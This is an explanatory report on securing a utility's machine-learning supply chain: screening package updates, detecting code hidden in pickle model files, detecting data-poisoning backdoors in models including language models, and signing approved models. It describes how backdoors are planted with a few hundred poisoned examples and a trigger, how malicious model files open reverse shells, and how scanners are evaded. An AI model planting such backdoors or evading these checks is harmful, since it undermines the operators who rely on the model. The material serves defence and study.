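Suppose the generator project uses version 4.1 of a package that reads data from the historian, and version 4.2 has just come out. Screening has to cover everything the update will install. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a harmless script that requested another package without specifying a version passed review. In the scenario, an attacker then published a malicious version of that package. No reviewer could have found malware that didn't exist yet, but specifying the version in advance would have prevented the attack.

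The team could screen the update as follows:

1. Check that the package name matches the one in the project's own documentation, especially if a coding agent proposed the change.
2. Wait about a week after the release, unless it fixes a serious flaw. Several package installers, including npm and uv, added a setting for this in 2025 and 2026, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026).
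3. Download the files with installation scripts turned off. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 72% of the malicious packages used such a script. List every dependency and record its exact version and hash.
4. Compare the release archive with the public source code and with version 4.1. Look for files that appear only in the archive, altered build scripts, new dependencies and a change of publisher.
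5. Run a malware scanner and a vulnerability scanner. Ask a language model to summarise the changes, then compare its summary with the release notes.
6. Install the update on an isolated machine with fake passwords and replayed generator readings. Run a complete training job. Record the files it opens, the connections it attempts and the processor time it uses, and compare them with the results for version 4.1.
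7. Have someone who did not request the update investigate each alarm and approve or reject the release. A maintenance engineer should look at any change in how the package treats missing or extreme readings, even if no scanner flagged it.
8. Put the approved files in the internal store and keep version 4.1 in case the team needs to go back.

Software can do most of steps 3 to 6, so a routine update should take little staff time. If the team can't explain an alarm, it should stay on version 4.1, since the generator model will normally work just as well with the old package for a few more weeks. The decision is harder when version 4.2 fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. The team could disconnect the affected machine or turn off the vulnerable feature until it finishes checking the new version.

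## Can a model file be checked for hidden code?

A model file needs screening, as a software package does, because opening it can run code. Scanners catch most known malicious files, but the most thorough scanners also flag many harmless ones. Storing a model in a format that can't hold code is usually safer, and most popular new models already use such a format.

### Why loading a model can run a program

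During training, a model is a collection of objects in the computer's memory, such as layers, settings and arrays of weights. To save it, developers convert these objects into a file, and another program later rebuilds them from it. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle.

A pickle file is a list of short instructions that Python carries out in order as it loads the file. Most do routine work, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. Others import a function from a Python library and call it with values from the file. Library developers rely on this feature because some objects need a special function to rebuild them. For example, *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an object saved as only a filename and a function that reads the weights from that file.

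Pickle doesn't limit which functions a file can call. An attacker can choose one that runs operating system commands, and Python will call it with the permissions of whoever loaded the file. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), the added instructions delete all the developer's files. A thief would more likely copy passwords and let the rest of the file rebuild a working model so nobody would notice.

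Code hidden in a model file can do harm when the file is loaded, before the model makes its first prediction. A utility that loads a vendor's generator model to test its accuracy will run any hidden code before the test begins.

Developers often use pickle without choosing to. PyTorch's usual model files contain pickle instructions, and scikit-learn, a library for small predictive models, saves its models with pickle or a variant called joblib.

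### Formats that store only numbers

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers, along with their names, sizes and types. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instruction for calling a function. Independent security audits have supported the format's reputation for safety.

In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues rated 15 model file formats by whether they can carry hidden code. The table covers the main formats and reflects later findings.

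| Format | Typical use | Can loading or running it execute hidden code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib, dill | PyTorch and scikit-learn models | Yes |
| Keras files | Neural networks built with Keras | Sometimes, through custom layers |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Neural networks built with TensorFlow | Sometimes, through operations that read files or use the network |
| NPY and NPZ | Arrays of numbers | Only if the user allows pickled objects inside them |
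| ONNX | Moving models between different tools | No known attacks, but some operations may be open to abuse |
| GGUF | Large language models | No known way |
| Safetensors | Weights | No known way |

Whether a file format is safe can depend on a setting. Zhao and colleagues rated NPY as safe, but Ali and Case found four malicious models in NumPy's array formats (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 2026). Since version 2.13, Keras has had a safe mode that restricts what a file can do while loading. If a user turns it off, the file may be able to run any code, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

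### Code and settings that come with the weights

A safetensors file doesn't include the program that uses the weights. A well-known library supplies this program for common designs, but the author of an unusual model may provide Python files alongside the weights. Hugging Face's software runs these files only if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. The user then has to trust that code completely, even if the weight file is safe.

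Datasets can carry the same risk. Zhao and colleagues found loading scripts in 6,578 of the 176,386 datasets they examined, and nine of the scripts were malicious. One stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. At the time, Hugging Face planned to stop running such scripts unless the user allowed it.

A safetensors model may also come with a pickle file. Developers often keep the old pickle version after converting a model, and a program with the wrong settings may load the old one instead. People who adapt large language models sometimes publish the new weights in safetensors but the training settings in pickle. An operator can avoid both problems by downloading only the files it needs and blocking pickle files from its internal store.

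Text settings, such as the generator model's alarm threshold or the factors that convert sensor readings into the model's units, can do harm without containing any code. An attacker could also tamper with the weights, and a safe format does not protect against that.

### How many malicious models are there?

Zhao and colleagues counted 760,999 models on Hugging Face in July 2024 and could analyse 705,991 of them. Their scanner, MalHug, found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800 of those analysed. Of the 91, 76 used pickle or a variant and 15 used Keras. Some of the 91 were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm.

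In a newer count, Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. They found none among 40,000 models from two other sites. By 19 August, they had scanned another 224,164 Hugging Face models and found 105 more.

That is about one malicious model in 2,300, more than three times the 2024 rate. The higher rate doesn't prove that attacks have become more common, because the studies used different scanners. The newer study also looked only at recent uploads, some of which Hugging Face has since removed. Ali and Case identify only four of their 146 malicious models as real-world malware.

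One of the four was labeled as a version of the language model Qwen2. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's computer. None of the site's scanners flagged the file, although checking its size would have raised suspicion. People or automated systems downloaded it 108 times in three days.

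In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained a reverse shell. The site's scanner had not marked them as unsafe. Hugging Face removed them within a day of learning about them.

Many people could be exposed to such files. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted over 2.1 billion monthly downloads of repositories that contained pickle models. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many of those users probably never loaded a pickle file. Repositories with only pickle models accounted for more than 400 million.

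New models rely on pickle much less. Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle models in 9.3%. The most popular of these models, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

All these figures come from public sites and don't cover the files that vendors send directly to utilities. Hidden code may be rarer in those files, but fewer people would be looking for it.

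### Blocklists and allowlists

A static scanner lists the functions that the instructions in a pickle file would call. A scanner that uses a blocklist, such as ModelScan, raises an alarm when any of those functions is on a list of dangerous ones. A blocklist is never complete, because Python and its libraries offer too many functions for anyone to identify every dangerous one in advance.

An allowlist accepts only functions that someone has judged safe. It can catch attacks that its developers did not foresee, but it also rejects unusual harmless models. In a test by Qin and colleagues, the scanner Fickling wrongly flagged 99.5% of the harmless files it could read because its allowlist is so short. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines an allowlist with a list of banned functions.

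Neither kind of list can separate harmless from harmful uses of the same function. For example, Python's "getattr" function looks up a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but many image-recognition models use it to rebuild their layers. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of it in model files, and none were malicious. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe", mostly because of this function, but all 21 were harmless.

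Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which only eight were malicious.

### Loading the file in isolation

An operator can also load the file on an isolated machine and record what happens. ModelShield, a tool by Ali and Case, does this and then gives the model an invented input to process. The second step is necessary because 19 of the first 41 malicious models did nothing harmful until they processed an input.

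Loading a model can produce thousands of requests to open files, start programs or use the network, and most of them come from the machine-learning library. ModelShield links each request to the step that caused it. It raises an alarm only when the requests are harmful in combination, such as reading a password file and then sending data to an outside address.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models that Kellas and colleagues collected for their own tests, but it caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Most of the files it missed did things that caused no real harm, such as printing a message. Nine either needed software missing from the test machine or targeted Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux. A utility whose production server uses Windows would therefore need to test models on a Windows machine.

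An older tool, described in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), also raised no false alarms on these models and caught 44 of the malicious ones. It checks for network connections and commands but not for harmful file access.

Like other dynamic analysis, isolated loading misses code that stays inactive during the test. It is also slower, with ModelShield typically taking 12 seconds per model and ModelScan about two, but a utility that receives a few models a year would hardly notice the difference.

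### PyTorch's restricted loader and PickleBall

A restricted loader opens the file normally but blocks calls to any function that isn't on its allowlist. This protects the user even if nobody has scanned the file. PyTorch introduced such a loader in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

PyTorch's list of allowed functions mainly covers its own, so some models from other libraries don't load. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 15.4% of them, at least one model needed a function the loader doesn't allow. Users can add functions to the list, but they have to judge for themselves which are safe. Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the restriction off.

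PickleBall makes a separate allowlist for each library. It works in four steps:

1. It finds the library's definition of the model in the source code, without running that code.
2. It works out which objects such a model can contain and which functions rebuild them.
3. It writes a list of what a model file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For one text-analysis library, these had 1,087 and 61 entries.
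4. It replaces Python's normal pickle loader and enforces both lists.

When a file tries to import something that isn't on the list, PickleBall inserts an empty placeholder and stops only if the program tries to use it. This way, old training records that the model no longer needs don't prevent it from loading. Making the lists takes about 14 seconds per library, and enforcing them slows loading by less than 3% on average.

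Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on harmless models from 16 libraries and on malicious files. Other researchers had found nearly all of the malicious files on Hugging Face. Ali and Case later ran more tools on the same collection. One of these tools, ModelAudit, is a static scanner that also looks for known vulnerabilities.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught or blocked (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
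|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One standard allowlist | 84 | 95 |
| ModelAudit | Blocklist and other static checks | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Blocklist and allowlist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Isolated loading | 47 | 0 |

Ali and Case found that one of the 84 files labeled malicious was harmless, as did Qin and colleagues. PickleBall therefore blocked all 83 malicious files and one more harmless file.

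PickleBall's failures were concentrated in a few libraries. It loaded every model from 11 of the 16 libraries, while two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO caused 44 of its 51 failures. Many YOLO files refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. A utility that uses one of the well-supported libraries could expect far fewer failures than the overall figure suggests. However, Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

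The perfect scores also apply only to the attacks in the collection. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find a harmful way to use permitted functions. In July 2026, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun showed in *ShadowPickle* that attackers could still evade scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader.

### DITTO judges how a function is used

DITTO, released in October 2026, tries to reduce false alarms by examining what a file does with each suspicious function. It lets the usual machine-learning library open the file, then simulates the pickle instructions and records the risky ones without running them. It removes routine steps from the record and passes the rest to a language model, which judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model.

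DITTO accepted a YOLO model that used the function "getattr" to fetch part of its own network, but flagged another file that used "eval" to run an attacker's code.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO three times on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models. It caught all the malicious models each time and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones, or 0.7%. PickleScan also missed none of the malicious files it could read, but it wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan missed 8.4% of the malicious files and couldn't read roughly a fifth of the collection.

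DITTO's results depend on the language model it uses. Qin and colleagues normally used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, though these were obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In seven of the 20 false alarms from the three main runs, the language model's verdict contradicted its reasoning.

DITTO withstood one prompt injection attempt, which is too little evidence to rely on. Nearly 9% of the files in the main test were malicious. The share on a public site is far lower, so many of DITTO's alarms there would probably be false. It would still be a useful second check after a simpler scanner, since it takes only about four seconds per file.

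### Better scanning or a different format?

Replacing pickle with safetensors removes the problem that all these tools address, because a safetensors file has no instructions to scan. The operator no longer depends on a blocklist being complete or a language model judging correctly. For a new neural network, the switch usually takes little extra work. The developers save the weights in safetensors and keep the code that defines the network in their usual repository, where reviewers can read it.

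Some models, such as decision trees built with scikit-learn, contain objects that safetensors can't store. If the generator model is a set of these trees, the developers could convert it to ONNX, provided the conversion supports everything the model does.

Older models are the main reason to keep improving scanners. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face were available only in pickle. Banning pickle from the site would break software that relies on these models. Kellas and colleagues expect pickle and other formats to coexist, partly because PyTorch users are familiar with pickle and conversion can cause compatibility problems.

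Converting an old model means loading the pickle file at least once. Someone should do this on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network connection, using a restricted loader if possible. They can then save the weights in the new format, rebuild the model and run both versions on the same past readings. If the outputs match, they can delete the pickle version from the production system.

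Suppose a vendor has 200 old PyTorch models, and PyTorch's restricted loader rejects 30 of them, the same 15% as in the Hugging Face sample. A script might convert the other 170 with little supervision. If each rejected model takes an engineer two days, the 30 will take 60 days of an engineer's time. Some may also need an old version of a library that no longer runs on current computers.

Retraining can be cheaper than converting when the original data is still available, as it would be for the generator model. But the new version will not make exactly the same predictions, so it needs another round of testing in the plant. A utility that already retrains four times a year could change the format at the next update.

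A utility can refuse pickle files more easily than Hugging Face can, because it uses few models and can specify the format in its contracts. If it can't yet replace an old pickle model, it should scan the file, test it in isolation and load it with the strictest allowlist that works. Giving the model read-only access to plant data and blocking its internet connections would limit the damage from any hidden code that got through.

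## Can tampering with what a model has learned be detected?

Tests can reveal some kinds of tampering, but no current method can show that a model is free of it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes the harmful code that malware scanners look for from the harmful rule that a backdoored model has learned. Such a rule can make the model give wrong answers when an attacker wants it to. The rule is stored as ordinary numbers in the model's weights, so a file in the safetensors format can contain it without containing any executable code.

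### How a model learns a backdoor

Training fits the weights to the recorded outcomes, whether those records are genuine or false. An attacker could plant the 61.7-degree backdoor described earlier by adding 200 records to the generator's training data in which a bearing overheats, one sensor reads exactly 61.7 degrees and no failure follows. The genuine records show that overheating leads to failure. With the weights that best fit both sets of records, the model predicts a higher risk of failure when a bearing overheats, except when that sensor reads 61.7 degrees, and its other predictions hardly change.

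An attacker who can write to a model's weights can change what it has learned without touching the original training data, either by training the model further or by calculating new values for some weights and inserting them directly.

The trigger can be more complicated than one value or phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces Trojans in neural networks back to 2013 and mentions later versions that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation. Others activate when a finished model is fine-tuned, or trained further on new examples. Such a Trojan could stay inactive during a vendor's tests and activate only after a utility adapts the model to its own plant.

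### Why accuracy tests miss it

Suppose the trigger occurs in one input in a million and the operator tests the model on 10,000 random inputs. Each test has a 0.999999 chance of missing the trigger, so the chance that all 10,000 miss it is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 99%.

| Random tests | Chance of meeting the trigger at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
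| 3,000,000 | 95% |

Even if a test happened to trigger the backdoor, the error would be easy to overlook. A model that is right 97% of the time makes about 300 mistakes in 10,000 tests, and the backdoor would add one more.

Real attackers can make detection even less likely by using a combination of readings that never occurs in normal operation as the trigger. They have good reason to, because a backdoor that activates by accident might be noticed. If the generator model makes one prediction a minute, a one-in-a-million trigger would occur by chance about once every two years.

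### How much data does an attacker have to poison?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of a language model's training data, which is a huge amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

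The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

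Checking a random sample of the data offers little protection when very few documents are poisoned. If 250 out of 100 million documents are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 chosen at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

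The harms in these experiments were narrow: gibberish, a switch from English to German, and compliance with harmful requests. A subtler behaviour, such as recommending the wrong valve setting in one particular situation, might need more examples. The experiments also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. None of the models predicted equipment failures from sensor data, so the figure of 250 cannot be used to estimate how many false records would compromise the generator model.

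### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion starts with a model output, such as "no failure", and searches for a small change that produces it when applied to many different inputs. If one tiny change works on almost every input, it may be a trigger.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI from 2020 to develop and test such methods. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models in the tests grew larger. But it needs a lot of computing power. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10²² possible five-token triggers, which is too many to try them all.

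Microsoft's scanner shortens the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored language models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 continuations with different settings. These often contain pieces of the poisoned examples.
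2. It picks out strings that recur in the continuations.
3. It places each string before ordinary requests and measures the effect. A real trigger makes the reply more predictable and very different from the usual one. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next word. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the request.
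4. It ranks the strings by how strongly they show these signs.

The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports a low false-alarm rate. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most of six models that had learned to write insecure code. It needs the model's weights, so a utility can't scan a model that it reaches only through a vendor's website.

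Microsoft's approach also depends on memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried it on a backdoor they had trained themselves, as reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*.

A trigger based on meaning, such as any text implying that the year is 2028, is even harder to detect because it has no fixed wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers from the model's internal calculations. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what harmful behaviour to look for.

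### Examining the model's internal activations

For each input, a neural network calculates many intermediate values, called activations, before it produces an output. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell harmful behaviour from normal behaviour using these values. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 99% on deliberately backdoored language models. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. Some of these probes worked without any examples of the trigger that activates the backdoor.

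*LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated inputs with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly, in models with one billion and eight billion weights. However, the internal features that detected the trigger did not always control the response, so switching one off could leave the backdoor working.

Once a model is running, a probe can raise an alarm when a trigger arrives. Using one before deployment requires inputs that activate the backdoor, and the operator usually has none. An attacker who knows about the probe might also train the model to evade it.

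*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* is a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to avoid detection. In its tests, some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches for the backdoor tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training. Untampered models also have jailbreaks, so finding one does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

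### Comparing the model with a trusted version

If two model files should be identical, any difference is a reason to reject the suspect one. The comparison is harder when a vendor has legitimately adapted a model, because fine-tuning can change every weight.

Weight analysis looks for statistical patterns that distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. It is fast and needs no test inputs, but it requires a collection of both kinds of model. Reese and colleagues report that it works best on small models and that the signs of tampering become too faint to detect in large ones. The method could suit the generator model, since a vendor can train hundreds of small versions for comparison. The detector would still learn to recognise only the kinds of backdoor the vendor thought to include.

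Haselhorst and colleagues look for a hidden rule in a suspect model by comparing its activations with those of a copy. To make the copy, they take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary requests. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden rule, because the ordinary requests don't trigger that rule. They then give both models 518 groups of new requests and rank the groups by how far the activations differ.

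The method scored 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order would score 0.18. For a backdoor with a fixed trigger string, it scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. When the researchers trained a model to evade the method, they could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. But they had deliberately included a few groups of requests close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, which may not be true of a collection of ordinary maintenance questions.

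### How far can a good test score be trusted?

TrojAI's evaluators tested detectors on models that the detectors' developers had not seen. In a 2024 round with language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. On 12 further models with weaker backdoors, which responded to their triggers less than 95% of the time, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, most detectors had performed well on weaker triggers.

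A trigger that suppresses the generator's warning 80% of the time is still useful to an attacker, and may be harder to find than one that never fails.

False alarms were another persistent problem, because clean models can develop similar weaknesses on their own. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans and cite a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. If most of the generator's past failures happened in summer, the model might learn to ignore warning signs in cold weather. The operator would want to fix this weakness, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

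Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team. No team found a way to remove a backdoor completely without risking damage to the model's normal performance.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering is meant to remove poisoned examples before the model learns from them. A filter for improbable text should catch documents full of gibberish. Another method trains a model on the data and checks for examples whose activations differ from those of others with the same label.

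False examples in fluent language are harder to spot. Souly and colleagues describe an attack by other researchers that taught a model to give the attacker's chosen response to a prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. Searching the data for the response would find nothing. A customer who receives only the finished model cannot filter the training data at all, so TrojAI left filtering out of its research.

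### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better detectors can't solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

In one attack, a company trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) for a customer and keeps a secret key. With this key, the company can change the model's answer to any input by slightly altering the input. The tampering is called "undetectable" if nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell the model from an honestly trained one.

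In the first version of the proof, the customer can only send inputs to the model and see the answers. The company adds a calculation that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if so, overrides the normal answer. To find even one such input, the customer would have to forge a signature. This method works with any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the extra calculation, so a customer who can examine the network might notice it.

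In the second version, the customer can see all the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed data and training method but tampers with the random numbers that the method needs. The proof applies to a simple network that calculates:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, training sets the weights wᵢ, and gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that training doesn't change. The company chooses the gᵢ so that, for a secret key k, every gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If the sum was 0.6, it becomes about −0.6, and "failure" turns into "no failure". To find this pattern in the gᵢ, the customer would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

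The second proof covers networks with one layer of random features, not the deep networks behind language models, whose training adjusts all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive further training. The backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

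Both versions also require an attacker who controls the training or the finished weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who only supplies false labels can't achieve the same secrecy. If a training method can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can use the same method to learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this argument. But the defender needs access to the model and a representative set of inputs labelled by whether they contain the trigger, so the result is more useful for investigating a known attack than for discovering one.

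Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor:

- The customer can require proof that the company carried out the training correctly, using random numbers that the customer supplied. Producing this proof takes much more computing than the training itself. It also works only if the customer knows exactly which training method to specify.
- The customer can train the delivered model further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. This may fail, because an attacker can build a network so that the usual training method leaves its weights unchanged.
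- The customer can add random noise to each input several times and average the answers. For the generator model, noise of about one degree would usually move a reading away from exactly 61.7 but hardly affect a bearing that is 20 degrees too hot. An attacker who expects this can choose a trigger that needs a larger change, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

### Checking the generator model

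The generator's operator has two advantages over someone who downloads a large language model. The operator's model is small enough to retrain from scratch, and its inputs must obey the laws of physics.

The first step is to retrain the suspect model from checked data. The operator compares the training copy with the originals in the data historian, and the failure labels with independent records, such as invoices for replacement bearings. An invoice dated a week after a period labelled "normal" would be a reason to investigate. Training then starts from new random weights on a clean machine, because starting from the suspect model could preserve its backdoor.

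The operator should then run both versions on several years of past readings. The versions will disagree slightly because training involves chance, but the readings on which they disagree shouldn't have much in common. If they differ strongly on 300 readings and one sensor shows 61.7 degrees in 250 of them, the operator has probably found the trigger. This comparison can't find a trigger that never occurs in the past readings. It also fails if the false records got through the data check, since both versions would have learned from them.

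The second step is to compare the model's prediction with a simple physical calculation. Suppose the bearing normally runs half a degree warmer than the cooling air for every 1% of load. With air at 25 degrees and the generator at 80% load, the bearing should be at about 65 degrees. If it is at 88 degrees and the model still gives a 2% chance of failure, someone should inspect the bearing. Poisoned training data can't affect this calculation if an engineer takes the formula from the manufacturer's specifications. But the calculation will miss faults that don't produce heat, and a falsified temperature reading would distort both the calculation and the model's prediction.

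The third step is to test the model on rare operating states, such as start-up, an emergency stop, full load on the hottest day of the year, a failed cooling fan and a sensor stuck at one value. The historian may contain only a few examples of each, so the operator will need simulated ones too. A maintenance engineer should write down the expected answers before seeing the model's.

The operator can also search for triggers systematically. Suppose the model uses the bearing temperature and 12 other readings, each with 1,000 possible values. The tester starts with a record of an overheating bearing, keeps its temperature fixed and tries every value of the other readings. The predicted risk may rise or fall gradually as the load changes, but it shouldn't suddenly vanish at a single value.

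| Readings that make up the trigger | Tests needed | Time at 10,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12,000 | About 1 second |
| Two | 66 million | Just under 2 hours |
| Three | 220 billion | About 8 months |

The first 12,000 tests would certainly find the 61.7-degree trigger, whereas 10,000 random tests had a 1% chance of finding a one-in-a-million trigger. The search would miss a trigger that depends on four readings or on a pattern over several hours.

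If any of these checks suggests tampering, the operator should replace the model instead of trying to repair it, and return to inspections at fixed intervals until the new one is ready. A utility can't retrain a large language model in this way. It can scan the weights if they are available, but Microsoft recommends its scanner only as one part of a wider defence. Reese and colleagues similarly advise organisations to combine testing before deployment with checks on the model's origin, input filtering and continuous monitoring.

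## How does an operator know that the approved model is the one running?

Screening and testing apply to a particular set of files, which somebody could swap afterwards. An operator that holds the files can use hashes and digital signatures to confirm that the model on the plant's server is the one that passed. These checks are much less useful for a model that runs in a vendor's cloud.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

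A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different one. Finding a second file with a given hash would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

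An operator can record the generator model's hash when approving it, then compute the hash again later and compare the two. Comparing hashes is less useful for a newly downloaded file, because an intruder who replaced the file on the vendor's website could also have replaced the hash published beside it.

A digital signature solves that problem with two related keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and gives customers the public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. An intruder without the private key can't sign a different file. Customers must still get the public key by a safe route, for instance with the contract.

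Private keys can leak, so the signing service Sigstore avoids keeping them. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The signer's software uses the key once and discards it. Sigstore records the signing in a public log called Rekor, which lets anyone check the signature, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

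The log accepts only additions. It combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. Changing an old entry would change that value. Proving that a signature is among a million entries takes about 20 hashes. A vendor can watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make, but it would probably find a thief's first signature too late to prevent it.

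### The OpenSSF model-signing specification

A model usually consists of several files. If each had its own signature, an attacker could combine genuine weights from one version with genuine settings from another. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, which uses one signature for the whole set. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the model with its hash. OMS works with any model format, and the signer can use Sigstore, a company's own certificates or a plain pair of keys.

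Hashing each file separately also saves time. At 500 megabytes per second, one process can hash a 50-megabyte generator model in a tenth of a second, but needs 33 minutes for a one-terabyte language model. Sixteen processes working on different files could hash the language model in about two minutes if the storage is fast enough.

Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 language models it publishes on Hugging Face. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) lists Google's model-sharing site Kaggle among the sites that have adopted OMS, but HiddenLayer described Google as still prototyping. It is unclear how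 many other publishers sign their models, and these examples don't show that vendors of industrial equipment do.

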